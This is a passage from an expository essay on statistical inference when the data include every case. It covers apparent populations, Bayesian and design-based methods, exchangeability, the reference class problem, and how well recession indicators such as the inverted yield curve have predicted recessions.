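Both the 6 and the 0.008 depend on the assumption that the same model held in all 600 months. Suppose instead that the true correlation was 0.90, but the average level of unemployment shifted once, halfway through, by two standard deviations. An economist who overlooked the shift and fitted one model to the whole period would find a correlation of about 0.95, with a standard error of 0.013. This estimate would be about four standard errors above the true value, because the shift makes unemployment seem more persistent than it was. The standard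 error does not account for this bias.

An economist can test for a single large shift, but other assumptions are harder to check. In the model above, for example, shocks fade at the same rate in recessions as in expansions. The 600 months to November 2026 include all six American recessions since 1980, which lasted only 58 months in total. To find out whether unemployment behaves differently in recessions, the economist has only these six short episodes. The economist can get precise estimates about recessions from the monthly data only by assuming that expansions are informative about them.

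### Choosing what to count

Besides months and cycles, a researcher can use as units the separate series that move during a single recession. The standard error then has a clear meaning without any assumption about future cycles.

Stock and Watson (2014) dated the peaks and troughs of American business cycles in *Estimating turning points using large data sets*. They imagined an infinitely large population of economic series, each measuring a different aspect of activity. Around the start of a recession, these series peak in different months. Stock and Watson defined the economy's turning point as the month around which those dates cluster most heavily (the mode), and also calculated their mean and median. This definition fixes the target quantity, which is what the estimate is meant to measure, before anyone calculates a standard error.

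Their data were 270 monthly series for 1959 to 2010, covering parts of industrial production, employment, sales and personal income. They estimated the dates of eight peaks and eight troughs, mostly with standard errors of 0.5 to 0.8 months. Most estimates were close to the NBER's dates. For the peak that the NBER placed in March 2001, however, the mean of the individual dates was 3.7 months earlier, with a standard error of 0.5 months.

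The choice of target can matter more than the sampling error. For the peak of December 2007, the mean was one month before the NBER's date and the mode was about six months before it, each with a standard error of half a month. Stock and Watson calculated these standard errors by assuming that the series are independent draws within each broad category. Closely related industries often turn together, so the true standard errors may be larger. They left that correction to later work.

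This is a sound use of a hypothetical population. It resembles Anderson's example of a price index, in which some prices represent all prices in the same year. The 270 series represent all the series that statisticians might have collected during the same recession. If Stock and Watson had found another 270, they could have dated the 2001 peak more precisely.

More series would not have shown how the next recession will behave. The method takes as known that a turning point occurred within 12 months of the NBER's date, so it gives no probability that a recession is coming. It also holds the recession fixed and varies only the series used to measure it. To predict how long the next recession will last, an economist needs to know how much recessions differ from one another, and 270 series covering eight recessions provide only eight recessions to compare.

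## When the data already include every case

Researchers who compare countries, or the US states, usually have data on all of them. *Statistical Inference for Apparent Populations* (Berk, Western and Weiss, 1995) calls the cases in such a dataset an apparent population. No other cases exist to collect, even in principle. A list of every past recession is also an apparent population.

Many researchers run significance tests on data that include every case, to ask whether chance alone could explain a result, even though they are unsure the tests apply. Western and Jackman (1994), in *Bayesian Inference for Comparative Research*, quoted two political scientists who kept using the tests "while remaining unsure of their applicability". Another author said that probability theory was unusable without random samples, but still marked the significant results with asterisks. In *What do statistical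 p-values mean when the sample = the population?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman published a question from a reader who listed five answers common among young researchers in Brazil, ranging from never interpreting a test on such data to always doing so. The answers conflict partly because they address different questions.

### Three questions about fifty states

Suppose that 20 states set a high speed limit on their highways and 30 set a lower one. Last year, in these invented figures, road deaths averaged 14 per 100,000 residents in the high-limit states and 11 in the others. Within each group, the states' rates had a standard deviation of 4. The usual formula gives the difference of 3.0 a standard error of

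√(4²/20 + 4²/30) ≈ 1.15.

The difference is 2.6 standard errors, so a researcher would report a p-value of about 0.01. A p-value is the probability that chance would produce a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. The meaning of "chance" here depends on the researcher's question.

The difference last year was 3.0. The data cover all 50 states, so the finite population correction reduces the sampling error to zero. Some states may have miscounted their deaths, but the figure of 1.15 does not measure such errors.

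*What will the difference be next year?* The states will be the same, but the weather, the traffic and drivers' luck will not. Suppose each state's rate varies from year to year around its own long-run level, independently of the other states, with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the groups will then typically change by

√(2 × (1/20 + 1/30)) ≈ 0.4.

This is much less than 1.15, because most of the difference between dangerous and safe states persists from year to year. But the states in a group may also have good or bad years together, for example if most of them lie in a region that has a hard winter. If each group has a shared yearly shock with a standard deviation of 0.5, the typical change rises to 1.1. The researcher needs several years of data to estimate the size of these shocks, since last year's data contain only one for each group.

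A researcher may want to know what process produced the difference, whether something makes high-limit states more dangerous or several dangerous states just happen to have high limits. The standard error of 1.15 is relevant to this question if the researcher assumes a mechanism of Haavelmo's kind, which gives each group an average rate and each state an independent departure from that average. It describes how far those departures might have moved the observed difference from the difference between the mechanism's average rates. The standard error would still be 1.15 if every state's rate stayed the same from year to year.

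| Question | Estimate | Typical error | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's difference | 3.0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Next year's difference | 3.0 | 0.4, or 1.1 with shared shocks | The year |
| The mechanism's difference | 3.0 | 1.15 | Each state's lasting departure from its group |

These figures do not show that high speed limits cause deaths. High-limit states may have longer and emptier roads, where drivers crash farther from a hospital, and a standard error does not account for such differences between states.

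### Reporting no test

Gill (2001), in *Whose Variance Is It Anyway?*, argued that researchers who run significance tests on data from the 50 states are mistaken because they already know the quantities they claim to infer, and that they should instead report how well their model fits the data. In the speed limit example, the division into two groups accounts for about 12% of the variation in death rates among the states. This figure needs no margin of error because it describes the states themselves.

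Hirschauer, Grüner and colleagues (2020), in *Can p-values be meaningfully interpreted without random sampling?*, agree that complete data leave "neither need nor room" for statistical inference. One of their examples is a study of education and birth rates in all United Nations member states. In their view, the study should simply have described the relationship it found.

This advice is right for anyone who only wants to know about the cases in the data. Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, give the example of a researcher who finds out what share of residents at a shelter for abused women want a restraining order. Staff planning help for the current residents can use that share as it stands. But Berk and Freedman point out that the staff learn nothing from it about women in other shelters or women who arrive next year.

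Western and Jackman accept that a researcher may do without inference, but argue that treating the data as free of uncertainty means claiming that things could not have turned out differently. They suggest imagining that the same historical conditions occurred again and asking whether the dataset would be identical.

That objection goes too far when applied to description. Someone who reports last year's road deaths without a margin of error need not believe that every crash was inevitable. The objection is stronger against a researcher who reports no margin and then attributes the whole difference of 3.0 to speed limits, leaving no room for chance. Few researchers stop at description, so the advice to report no test has not ended the debate.

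### Testing against a hypothetical population

In *Zur statistischen Analyse von Vollerhebungen* ("On the statistical analysis of complete surveys", 2005), the political scientists Andreas Broscheid and Thomas Gschwend argue that researchers testing a general explanation need statistical inference even when their data are complete and perfectly measured. Their earlier paper, *Augäpfel, Murmeltiere und Bayes* (2003), recommended either assuming a hypothetical population or using Bayesian methods.

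Discrimination cases show why someone might want such a test. Berk and Freedman describe a district with 1,084 people on probation, of whom 34% are black. Over six months, probation officers cite 119 people for breaking the rules, and 45% of those cited are black. Both figures are complete counts. The dispute is about whether officers treat black and white probationers alike. The usual test compares the citations with 119 random draws from a pool that is 34% black. The gap is 2.4 standard errors, and random draws would produce one this large in the same direction about 1% of the time.

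Berk and Freedman object that a race-neutral process need not look like random draws. Officers supervise some offenders more closely than others, and one citation may make an officer stricter in the next case. They simulated officers who have a 50% chance of issuing a citation if the previous case led to one, and a 10% chance if it did not. With 100 cases, the usual formula gives the citation rate a standard error of 3.8 percentage points, but the correct figure is 5.8, about 50% larger. If the standard error of the gap in the probation figures were also 50% larger, the gap would be 1.6 standard errors instead of 2.4, which is below the usual threshold of about 2.

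An investigator might miss the problem. In a second simulation, the officer compares each case with one of the previous four, chosen at random. The correct standard error is then 6.2 points, but the correlation between consecutive cases is only about 0.12, which is hard to detect in 100 cases.

Berk and Freedman conclude that anyone who applies the usual formula to data that nobody sampled makes a factual claim about how the world produced the data, and has to defend it. Calling the data a sample from an imaginary population does not help, because researchers define that population as whatever the data could be a random sample from. They write that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary." They also distrust corrections for dependence, which add assumptions that are just as hard to check. They would rather repeat a study, or use its results to forecast what another study will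 find.

In the speed limit example, a researcher would have to justify treating the states' departures from their group averages as independent, even though neighbouring states share weather, roads and drivers. It would also be hard to say what the hypothetical population contains, including whether every imagined version of the 50 states would have the same federal safety rules and fuel prices. A more convincing test would be to use last year's difference between the groups to forecast next year's, or to check whether Canadian provinces with different limits show a similar difference.

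Hirschauer and colleagues are a little more willing to accept a hypothetical population. They think it can make sense if the data come from a fairly stable system that will keep operating after the period they cover. But the researcher has to state how long the system is supposed to last, since nobody can judge the claim otherwise. They also note that if a researcher surveys the 100 students in a classroom and treats the answers as output from a random process, the conclusion applies only to the process for those 100 students. By the same reasoning, a test on the 50 states is about other ways those states might have turned out, and gives no information about Canada.

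A researcher who can defend a hypothetical population may still use the wrong formula. Leaving the finite population correction out of a survey's standard error is not enough when the survey samples each region or other group separately, as Graubard and Korn (2002) show in *Inference for Superpopulation Parameters Using Sample Surveys*. The usual formula for such surveys counts only the variation within regions because the survey covers every region, but the mechanism that produced the data could also have produced different regions.

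### Bayesian inference

Berk, Western and Weiss proposed Bayesian inference for apparent populations, a year after Western and Jackman set out the reasoning. Conventional statistics treats a probability as a frequency over many repetitions, such as how often a confidence interval would contain the true value. Western and Jackman object that this is little use if everyone agrees that the repetitions are impossible. A researcher with only one history to study cannot know whether the interval computed from it contains the true value.

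A Bayesian uses probability for a person's degree of belief, which makes sense for an event that happens only once. The researcher states a belief before seeing the data, called a prior, and combines it with the data to get a new belief, called a posterior. In simple cases, the posterior average is a weighted average of the prior and the estimate, in which each one's weight is 1 divided by its variance. Suppose a researcher expects no difference between the two groups of states, give or take 1 death per 100,000. The posterior average is

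(0/1² + 3.0/1.15²) / (1/1² + 1/1.15²) ≈ 1.3,

with a standard deviation of about 0.8. A researcher who starts with almost no opinion, and allows for a difference of 10 either way, ends up with about 3.0, give or take 1.1.

Western and Jackman see this use of outside knowledge as an advantage. Studies of rich democracies often cover only 15 to 21 countries, and the causes of interest tend to occur together, so the data alone cannot separate their effects. Historians and area specialists know a lot about these countries that a conventional analysis leaves out.

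The journal *Sociological Methodology* published the 1995 proposal with comments by Kenneth Bollen, Glenn Firebaugh and Donald Rubin. Bollen's comment dealt with significance tests. Firebaugh's was titled *Will Bayesian Inference Help? A Skeptical View*. Rubin, a leading Bayesian, discussed calibration, a subject he returned to in *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician* (2019). A calibrated statistician uses procedures whose statements made with 90% confidence are right about nine times in ten over the long run. Calibration therefore also relies on repetition, but across a statistician's many different statements instead of across reruns of a single history.

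Scepticism is reasonable because the Bayesian calculation above still uses the standard error of 1.15, which assumes that the states depart from their group averages independently. If neighbouring states resemble one another, both posteriors are too narrow. Bayesian inference gives probability a meaning that suits unique events, but it still needs a model of how the data arose, and Berk and Freedman's demand for evidence applies to that model too.

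### Gelman and King model what varies between elections

Gelman's own answer starts from what the researcher wants to predict. In *How does statistical analysis differ when analyzing the entire population rather than a sample?*, he offers two ways to think about a regression on the 50 states. The researcher can treat the states as part of a larger set that includes future cases, and then the relevant uncertainty comes from variation between years. Or the researcher can write down a probability model for the unobserved influences on the outcome and derive standard errors from it. Gelman later stressed that differences among states within a year differ from changes in one state between years. He argued that including both in a model turns a rather philosophical question about complete data into a technical one.

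His example is Gelman and King's (1990) study of state elections, *Estimating the Electoral Consequences of Legislative Redistricting*. American states redraw their electoral districts after every census, and the party in charge can draw them to its advantage. Gelman and King wanted to know how much the new boundaries of 1971 changed the elections for the lower houses of Ohio, Connecticut and Wisconsin. They had the results for every district in the seven elections from 1968 to 1980.

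They mainly wanted to estimate partisan bias, which compares how many seats each party would win with the same share of the vote. If Democrats would win 56% of the seats with 52% of the vote, but Republicans would win only 52% of the seats with that vote, the bias is four points in the Democrats' favour. Researchers cannot observe this directly in a single election, because each party receives only one share of the vote. Earlier researchers had compared several elections, but a state usually holds only about five before it redraws the map.

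Gelman and King instead took one election and worked out how it might have gone differently. Their model is

uᵢₜ = γᵢ + δₜ + eᵢₜ,

where uᵢₜ is the Democratic vote in district i at election t (on a logarithmic scale that keeps shares between 0 and 100%), γᵢ is the district's usual leaning, δₜ is the swing across the whole state and eᵢₜ is the district's own random variation. They could then simulate other elections with the same districts, a range of statewide swings and fresh random variation.

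The simulation needs a realistic size for the random variation, and one election cannot supply it, because a district's usual leaning and its luck on the day are mixed together. Gelman and King therefore compared elections from 1972 to 1980 in pairs. For each pair, they removed the statewide swing and measured how much the districts' votes had changed around it. They divided the variance of these changes into two parts:

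variance between two elections = 2σ² + real change in the electoral system.

Here σ is the standard deviation of a district's random variation, and it counts twice because each of the two elections has its own random variation. Real change should grow with the number of years between elections, but random variation should not. Gelman and King fitted a line to the variances and took its value at a gap of zero years. This gave a σ of about 0.2 in each state, or roughly five percentage points of the vote in a closely fought district.

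This figure let them calculate a standard error for each election's bias, even though they had the results from every district. In Ohio, where Democrats drew the new boundaries, a strong Republican bias became a slight Democratic one. The change was far larger than random variation would explain, and it lasted through 1980. Connecticut's Republicans gained a clear advantage, but it had disappeared by the end of the decade. In Wisconsin, where the parties agreed on the map, the results changed no more after redistricting than they did between most other elections.

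The study answers much of Berk and Freedman's criticism, because its hypothetical population consists of other elections in the same districts and the amount of variation comes from real repeated elections. Berk and Freedman could still object to the assumption that each district's random variation is independent of its neighbours'. Gelman and King made this assumption because they lacked the data to do otherwise. They thought it was unlikely to bias the estimates, but if neighbouring districts do vary together, the standard errors are probably too small.

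The same method would improve the speed limit example. Ten years of death rates would show how much each state varies from year to year and how much the states in a group vary together. A researcher could then replace the guesses of 0.4 and 1.1 with an estimate. More years would add little information about the process behind the lasting differences, though, because there would still be only 50 states.

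### Predicting a country's next election

A national election is harder to predict than next year's road deaths because a country holds so few elections. Germany (West Germany until 1990) held 21 federal elections from 1949 to 2025. Twenty of them took place with a sitting chancellor, and the chancellor's party kept the post after 15. We therefore have only 20 past German cases from which to estimate how likely the chancellor's party is to keep the post next time.

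A researcher who reports no test will say, correctly, that the record is 15 out of 20, or 75%, with no sampling error. This figure describes past elections, and anyone who then uses it as the probability for the next one is making a forecast without giving a reason for it.

Assuming a hypothetical population means treating the 20 results as draws from a process that gives the chancellor's party the same chance each time. The standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/20), or 9.7 percentage points. Berk and Freedman would ask why the draws should be independent, since a party that loses may change its leader and policies before the next election. They would also want to test the claim on new elections, but Germany holds one only about every four years. Reducing the standard error to five points would take 75 elections, or about 300 years.

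Hirschauer and colleagues would ask how long the process is assumed to have been stable. The chancellor's party kept the post after 11 of the 12 elections up to 1994, but after only 4 of the 8 since. Someone who thinks German politics changed in the 1990s would put the chance nearer 50% than the overall 75%. The standard error of 9.7 points assumes that no such change occurred.

A Bayesian can at least give a direct answer. Someone who starts out considering every value of the chance equally plausible arrives at 73% for the next election. Someone who starts at 50%, as firmly as if they had already seen 20 elections with half going each way, arrives at 62.5%. The record is too short to bring these estimates close together. Checking the calibration of such forecasts would take unreasonably long using Germany alone, but a forecaster who covers many countries could do it in a reasonable time.

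Gelman's approach would use the votes as well as the winners. Germany has 299 constituencies, so each election provides a lot of data. Suppose a party's national vote typically swings by 5 percentage points between elections, and each constituency departs from the national swing by another 4. The typical error in predicting the party's average constituency vote from the last election is then

√(5² + 4²/299) ≈ 5.0.

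Almost all of this comes from the national swing, so thousands more constituencies would make no difference. Gelman and King did not face this problem, because they asked how many seats a party would win with a given vote, not what the vote would be. A forecaster has to estimate the size of national swings from the 20 that have occurred, which would leave the figure of 5 points uncertain by about 0.8 points. The forecaster also has to decide whether to pool swings from elections that put three parties in parliament with swings from elections that put in six.

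## Which cases are comparable, and how much a few of them show

Choosing which German elections to pool means judging which ones are comparable. Around 1930 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave such judgements an exact form, which statisticians now call exchangeability. A person considers cases exchangeable if they think the order and labels of the cases carry no information about the outcomes. They therefore give the sequence "kept, kept, lost" the same probability as "lost, kept, kept".

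This definition does not require a population, a random draw or independence. Someone who sees nine heads in ten tosses of a possibly bent coin will expect another head, so the tosses are not independent, but their order still does not matter.

The judgement that cases are exchangeable can be hard to defend. In the 20 German elections, for example, most of the defeats of the chancellor's party came after 1994. If every order of results were equally likely, the first 12 elections would contain at most one of the five defeats only about 6% of the time. This is a reason to doubt that the elections are exchangeable, but a weaker one than it looks, because the dividing year was chosen after seeing the results.

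### From order to probability

De Finetti's representation theorem shows what follows from the judgement. *A Third Information-Theoretic Approach to Finite de Finetti Theorems* (2023) states it for an infinite sequence of yes-or-no outcomes: the sequence is exchangeable if and only if its probabilities are a mixture of independent trials that share one chance of success. In symbols,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫₀¹ θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dμ(θ),

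where each x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, s is the number of successes, θ is a possible chance of success, and μ describes how the person's belief is spread over the values of θ.

A person who thinks the order irrelevant must therefore reason as if there were one unknown chance θ, the same for every case, though they need not believe that such a chance exists. Haavelmo's economist has to propose a mechanism before calculating anything, whereas de Finetti's forecaster only has to judge whether order matters, and a constant chance and a prior follow from judging that it doesn't. The inference then depends entirely on that judgement, which is close to the one Keynes wanted when he said that statistical inference rests on analogy.

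The formula can fail for a finite sequence. Suppose an urn holds one red and one black ball and someone draws both. The two possible orders each have probability ½, so the draws are exchangeable. Two reds are impossible, so under the formula the average of θ² must be zero. Then θ itself must be zero and a red ball could never be drawn, but in this example one always is.

An exact version for finite sequences uses urns instead of coins. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (2024) explains that the outcomes behave like draws without replacement from an urn whose contents the person does not know. The housing officer who visits households from a list is in a similar position, but a computer made the officer's draw random, whereas here the person has to judge that the outcomes can be treated like random draws.

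The coin version remains a good approximation when the observed cases are a small part of a longer exchangeable series. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) gives a bound on the error that Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved in 1980. If k yes-or-no cases belong to an exchangeable series of n, some mixture of coin-like trials matches their probabilities to within 4k/n. For eight cases in a series of 1,000, the error is at most about 3 percentage points. For eight in a series of 34, the bound is 94 points, which is too loose to be useful.

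The formula therefore still relies partly on a hypothetical population, in the form of a belief about future cases. A forecaster who applies it to recessions assumes that hundreds more could occur, all exchangeable with those on record. At the pace since 1854, the United States would take almost 5,000 years to have 1,000 recessions.

### One case, many classes

De Finetti defined comparable cases, but his theorem does not help find them. The English logician John Venn had described the difficulty in the 19th century. Every person or event has countless attributes, so it belongs to countless classes, and the frequency of an outcome can differ from one class to the next. Venn imagined that nine in ten English people are harmed by living in Madeira, while nine in ten people with consumption benefit from it. John Smith, who is English and has consumption, belongs to both classes, and the two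 frequencies support opposite conclusions about whether he should go.

The reference class problem is the problem of choosing which group of cases to use when giving a new case a probability. Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher who defined probability as a long-run frequency, advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. If John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis in Madeira, his doctor would look for records of other English people with tuberculosis there. But narrower classes contain fewer cases, and a class that matched Smith in every detail would contain only him.

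Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem affects every account of probability that gives useful guidance, including accounts based on degrees of belief, though people often treat it as a problem for frequency theories alone. Hájek's solution is to treat probability as always relative to a condition. Smith has one chance of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive, and neither is *the* chance. This removes the puzzle about which number is true, but Hájek concedes that Smith still has to decide which one to act on.

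*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for forecasters who make many predictions, although they cannot solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million policies can check whether its predictions come true on average among smokers, among women and in many other groups, but 34 recessions are too few for such checks.

### Which recessions belong on the list

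Choosing a reference class for recessions starts with defining a recession. Christina and David Romer, economists who were members of the NBER's dating committee, reviewed a century of the NBER's decisions in *NBER Business Cycle Dating* (2019) and found that the criteria had changed repeatedly, with the largest break around 1929. The earlier dates were based on written accounts of business conditions and a few indexes that measured activity relative to its trend, while the later ones were based on the level of activity.

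That change affects the measured length of recessions. In a growing economy, activity can fall behind its trend before it starts to shrink, and it can start growing again before it matches the trend's pace. Measuring against the trend tends to move peaks earlier and troughs later, which makes recessions look longer. Romer (1994), in *Remeasuring Business Cycles*, applied a consistent rule to data for 1884 to 1940 and found dates that cast doubt on the usual view that recessions have become shorter. The fall in their average length after 1945 may therefore be partly due to the change in measurement. Romer and Romer want the NBER either to redo the early dates or to list them separately.

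Romer and Romer also suggest a new definition of a recession. The NBER looks for a significant decline in economic activity, while they would look for a large and rapid rise in slack, meaning workers and equipment that the economy could use but does not. In Japan, where trend growth is low, falls in output between 2012 and 2019 produce four candidate recessions. A definition based on slack gives at most one, and unemployment drifted down throughout the period. In the United States, the new definition might remove the recession of 1945. Output fell sharply when the war ended, but unemployment rose only from 1.1% to 4.0%, partly because many women left the labour force. Romer and Romer expect the list of US recessions since 1948 to stay almost the same.

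Suppose a forecaster wants the chance that the next recession will last more than a year. The NBER's dates give several answers.

| Reference class | Recessions | Lasted more than 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| The whole list, from 1857 | 34 | 21 (62%) |
| From 1929 | 15 | 5 (33%) |
| From 1929, without 1945 | 14 | 5 (36%) |
| From 1948 | 12 | 3 (25%) |
| From 1980 | 6 | 2 (33%) |

The start date affects the result far more than the disputed recession of 1945 does. The 62% figure is the hardest to defend because it depends on dates that Romer and Romer consider incomparable with the rest. There is not enough evidence to choose among the other figures, since one more long recession would raise the figure for the period since 1980 from 33% to 43%.

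A narrower class can also make a forecast worse. Zarnowitz (1987), in *The Regularity of Business Cycles*, showed that wartime expansions tended to be long. Leaving out the five wartime cycles lowers the average length of American cycles up to 1982 from 51 months to 46, and the standard deviation from 22 to 16. An economist in 1982 who expected peace had good reason to use only the peacetime cycles, which would have narrowed the forecast range for the next cycle from 6–96 months to 12–80. All four cycles that followed lasted longer than 80 months.

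### Eight signals and eight recessions

Suppose a warning signal has appeared eight times and a recession has followed each time. There are three standard ways to calculate what this record implies.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace began by treating every value of the chance θ as equally plausible. With that prior, de Finetti's formula gives eight successes in a row a probability of ∫θ⁸dθ = 1/9, and nine in a row a probability of 1/10. The chance of a ninth success after eight is therefore 1/10 divided by 1/9, or 0.90. In general, after s successes in n cases, Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next case is a success at (s + 1)/(n + 2).

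The British statistician Harold Jeffreys used a prior that puts more weight on chances near 0 and 1. The rule becomes (s + ½)/(n + 1), which gives 8.5/9, or 0.94.

The last calculation uses no prior. It finds the value of θ at which eight successes in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

θ⁸ = 0.05, so θ = 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.69.

This is the one-sided 95% lower bound, the lowest chance that is reasonably consistent with the record. It does not conflict with the other two figures, because they are predictions for the next signal.

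All three calculations assume that the next signal has the same unknown chance of being right as the previous eight, and that, given this chance, the outcomes are independent. The arithmetic cannot test these assumptions, because it would give the same 0.90 if the eight signals had come from eight different countries or from an economy that no longer exists.

The 0.90 is the chance of a recession given the signal. People often quote the chance of the signal given a recession instead, for example by saying that an indicator gave warning of every recession. The two can differ greatly. Since 1969, American recessions have begun in about 14% of calendar years. If, over 100 years at that rate, an indicator gave a warning before all 14 recessions but also in 17 of the 86 other years, the chance of a warning given a recession would be 100%, while the chance of a recession given a warning would be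 14/31, or 45%.

### How searching produces perfect records

The calculations also assume that nobody picked the signal because of its record. Suppose an analyst tests 1,000 indicators that have nothing to do with recessions, each of which is right half the time. Each has a (½)⁸, or 1 in 256, chance of being right eight times out of eight, so about four of the 1,000 will have perfect records by luck. Laplace's rule gives each of those four a 90% chance of being right next time, but the true chance is 50%.

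A good indicator among the 1,000 would not help much. If one of them were right 95% of the time, it would have a 66% chance of a perfect record, but about four others would have perfect records by luck. An indicator with a perfect record would therefore have only about a one-in-seven chance of being the good one, and about a 57% chance of being right next time.

Economists have searched on this scale. Romer and Romer quote an account of how Mitchell and Burns picked 21 indicators in 1937 from the several hundred series that the NBER had analysed. Geoffrey Moore repeated the exercise after the war, and the 21 indicators he published in 1950 differed substantially from the first list. Luck in the original selection would explain some of the difference, although the economy and the available data had also changed.

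The usual remedy is to count only the cases that came after someone chose the indicator. Of the 1,000 useless indicators, about 62 would be right the first four times. Only about four of these would also be right the next four times, so new successes are much better evidence than old ones. However, leaving out the earlier cases makes a short record even shorter.

### The yield curve

The best-known real signal of this kind is the inverted yield curve. The yield curve compares the interest rates on government debt of different lengths. Investors usually earn more for lending for ten years than for three months, and the curve is inverted when they earn less. *Why the Treasury yield curve is important* (Phillips, 2026) gives one theory of why this might precede a recession. Banks borrow for short periods and lend for long ones, so an inversion removes much of the profit from new loans. Banks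 then lend less, which slows the economy.

According to Phillips, the yield curve, measured by three-month and ten-year rates, inverted before eight recessions in a row between 1969 and 2020, without a false alarm. It inverted again in November 2022 and stayed inverted until 2025. Economists at the Canadian bank BMO calculated that earlier inversions had come six to 17 months before a recession, so one should have begun by April 2024, but none did.

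| Period | Inversions that preceded a recession | Recessions that came after an inversion |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–2020 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 1969–2026 | 8 of 9 | 8 of 8 |
| With the earlier cases that BMO counts | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The failure lowers Laplace's figure from 0.90 to 0.82 and the lower bound from 0.69 to 0.57. It does not change the chance of an inversion given a recession, so anyone who quotes that figure can still claim a perfect record since 1969.

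The perfect record also depended on where the count began. BMO lists a false alarm in 1966 and two earlier recessions that the curve missed. The eighth success is also doubtful, because the bond traders who inverted the curve in 2019 could not have foreseen the pandemic that caused the 2020 recession. If the 2019 inversion counts as a false alarm, the record since 1969 is seven out of nine.

Campbell Harvey, the economist most closely associated with the indicator, first studied it in a 1986 dissertation. In the investment newsletter *The Man Behind the Best Recession Indicator Flips His Position*, Eversole says the dissertation covered four recessions. The other four successes came later, so the record on new cases is four out of five. Laplace's rule gives 0.71 for that record, and the lower bound is 0.34.

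Finding a lucky indicator by searching through many is still a poor explanation for the yield curve's whole record. A signal given at a random date would be right less often than a coin toss, because between 1969 and 2020 only about a fifth of months had a recession beginning within the next 17 months. If 1,000 indicators had each given eight signals at random dates, the chance that any of them was right every time would be below 1%. But beating random dates does not make the yield curve special, because many economic series move with the business cycle, and any that tends to give a signal late in an expansion would also do much better than random dates.

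The Star's *US recession prediction likely to be wrong* (2023) reported Harvey saying in January 2023 that the indicator was "eight for eight" but that he thought it was giving a false signal. One of his reasons was that the indicator had become famous, so companies and households might prepare for a recession and help prevent it. He therefore did not consider the ninth inversion exchangeable with the first eight. He was right, but a year later, with the curve still inverted, he told an interviewer to expect a downturn in 2024. Outside knowledge can improve on a simple count, but it is hard to know when to trust it.

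### Explaining the missing recession

More elaborate models rest on the same few recessions. In *The Term Spread As Recession Predictor, Post-2024*, Chinn (2026) used a model that estimates the probability of recession from the short-term interest rate and the gap between long and short rates. Fitted to data for 1960 to 2018, with any probability above 33% counted as a warning, the model caught every recession since 1960 except the pandemic one and gave a false alarm for 2024. When Chinn refitted it with the later years included, it no longer caught the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09, and still gave the false alarm.

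Econbrowser's *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026) describes a study by Menzie Chinn and Laurent Ferrara of why the predicted recession did not arrive. The relationship between the term spread and recessions might have changed after 2020, the model might have left out something important, or the miss might have been chance. Chance is a serious possibility, because an indicator that is right 90% of the time is still wrong once in ten.

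Chinn and Ferrara preferred the explanation that the model had omitted a variable, the debt service ratio, which is the share of income that borrowers spend on debt payments. Adding it raised the model's fit from 0.26 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1 and removed the false alarm. In Reichenbach's terms, the ratio puts the 2022 inversion in a narrower class than inversions in general. Chinn and Ferrara tried several additions after seeing the failure and favoured the one that worked, which is a reason to doubt the result. But in 2020 Claudio Borio and colleagues had already linked the ratio to recessions, and the corrected model does not predict a 2024 recession even when fitted only to data from before that year.

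Checks in other countries give mixed results. Adding the debt service ratio also removes the false alarm in Germany, but the Canadian model in Econbrowser's *The Canadian Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026) still predicts a recession with the ratio included.

The German signal may not even have been false. The curve inverted in December 2022, and a simple model put the probability of recession at 70%. Econbrowser's *What Did the German Term Spread Predict for 2024?* (2026) quotes an International Monetary Fund paper that describes a "pronounced recession" in Germany in 2023–24. But the German Council of Economic Experts has not declared one, and neither has the Economic Cycle Research Institute, a private body that dates recessions in many countries. Canada has at least three competing lists of recessions. Adding countries gives an economist more cases, but also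 more disputes about whether a prediction succeeded.

The US yield curve is not giving a new signal. Phillips put the gap between the ten-year and three-month rates at about one percentage point in September 2026, and EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no signals as of Dec. 3* (2026) reported that the gap between the ten-year and two-year rates was also positive, at 0.22 points. The indicator would need five more correct signals in a row to bring its lower bound back to 0.69, which would take more than 30 years at the rate of the past half-century.

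## Methods that do not need a population

A researcher can learn from only six cases without assuming that they came from a larger population. The most reliable way is to choose at random which cases receive a treatment. The researcher then knows the probability of each possible assignment, just as the housing officer knew the probability of drawing each address.

### When a lottery assigns the treatment

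Suppose a country has six provinces, and its government wants to know whether a lower speed limit reduces road deaths. It picks three provinces at random and lowers the limit there. The next year, deaths per 100,000 residents are 7, 8 and 9 in those provinces and 10, 12 and 14 in the others, so the averages are 8 and 12.

There is no sampling error, because the data cover every province. But nobody knows how many people would have died in the first three provinces under the old limit, or in the other three under the new one. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) point out in *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis* that this uncertainty remains even when a researcher observes every case, because the researcher sees only one of the two possible outcomes for each case.

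The lottery makes it possible to calculate a p-value. If the new limit had no effect in any province, each province would have had the same death rate whichever lot it drew. The lottery would only have decided which three figures to average together. The number of ways to draw three provinces from six is

6!/(3! × 3!) = 20,

and all are equally likely. Only one puts the three lowest figures together, so a useless speed limit would produce a result this favourable with probability 1/20, or 0.05. This is a one-sided p-value, which counts only results in the expected direction.

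With three of six provinces treated, there are 20 possible draws, so the p-value cannot be below 0.05. A few more provinces would lower that minimum considerably. If the third province had recorded 11 deaths instead of 9, two of the 20 draws would have looked at least as favourable, and the p-value would have been 0.10.

| Cases | Treated | Possible assignments | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
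| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.167 |
| 6 | 3 | 20 | 0.050 |
| 8 | 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 5 | 252 | 0.004 |

Random assignment also gives a standard error. When the data cover every case, the variance of the difference between the two averages is

S₁²/n₁ + S₀²/n₀ − S_θ²/n.

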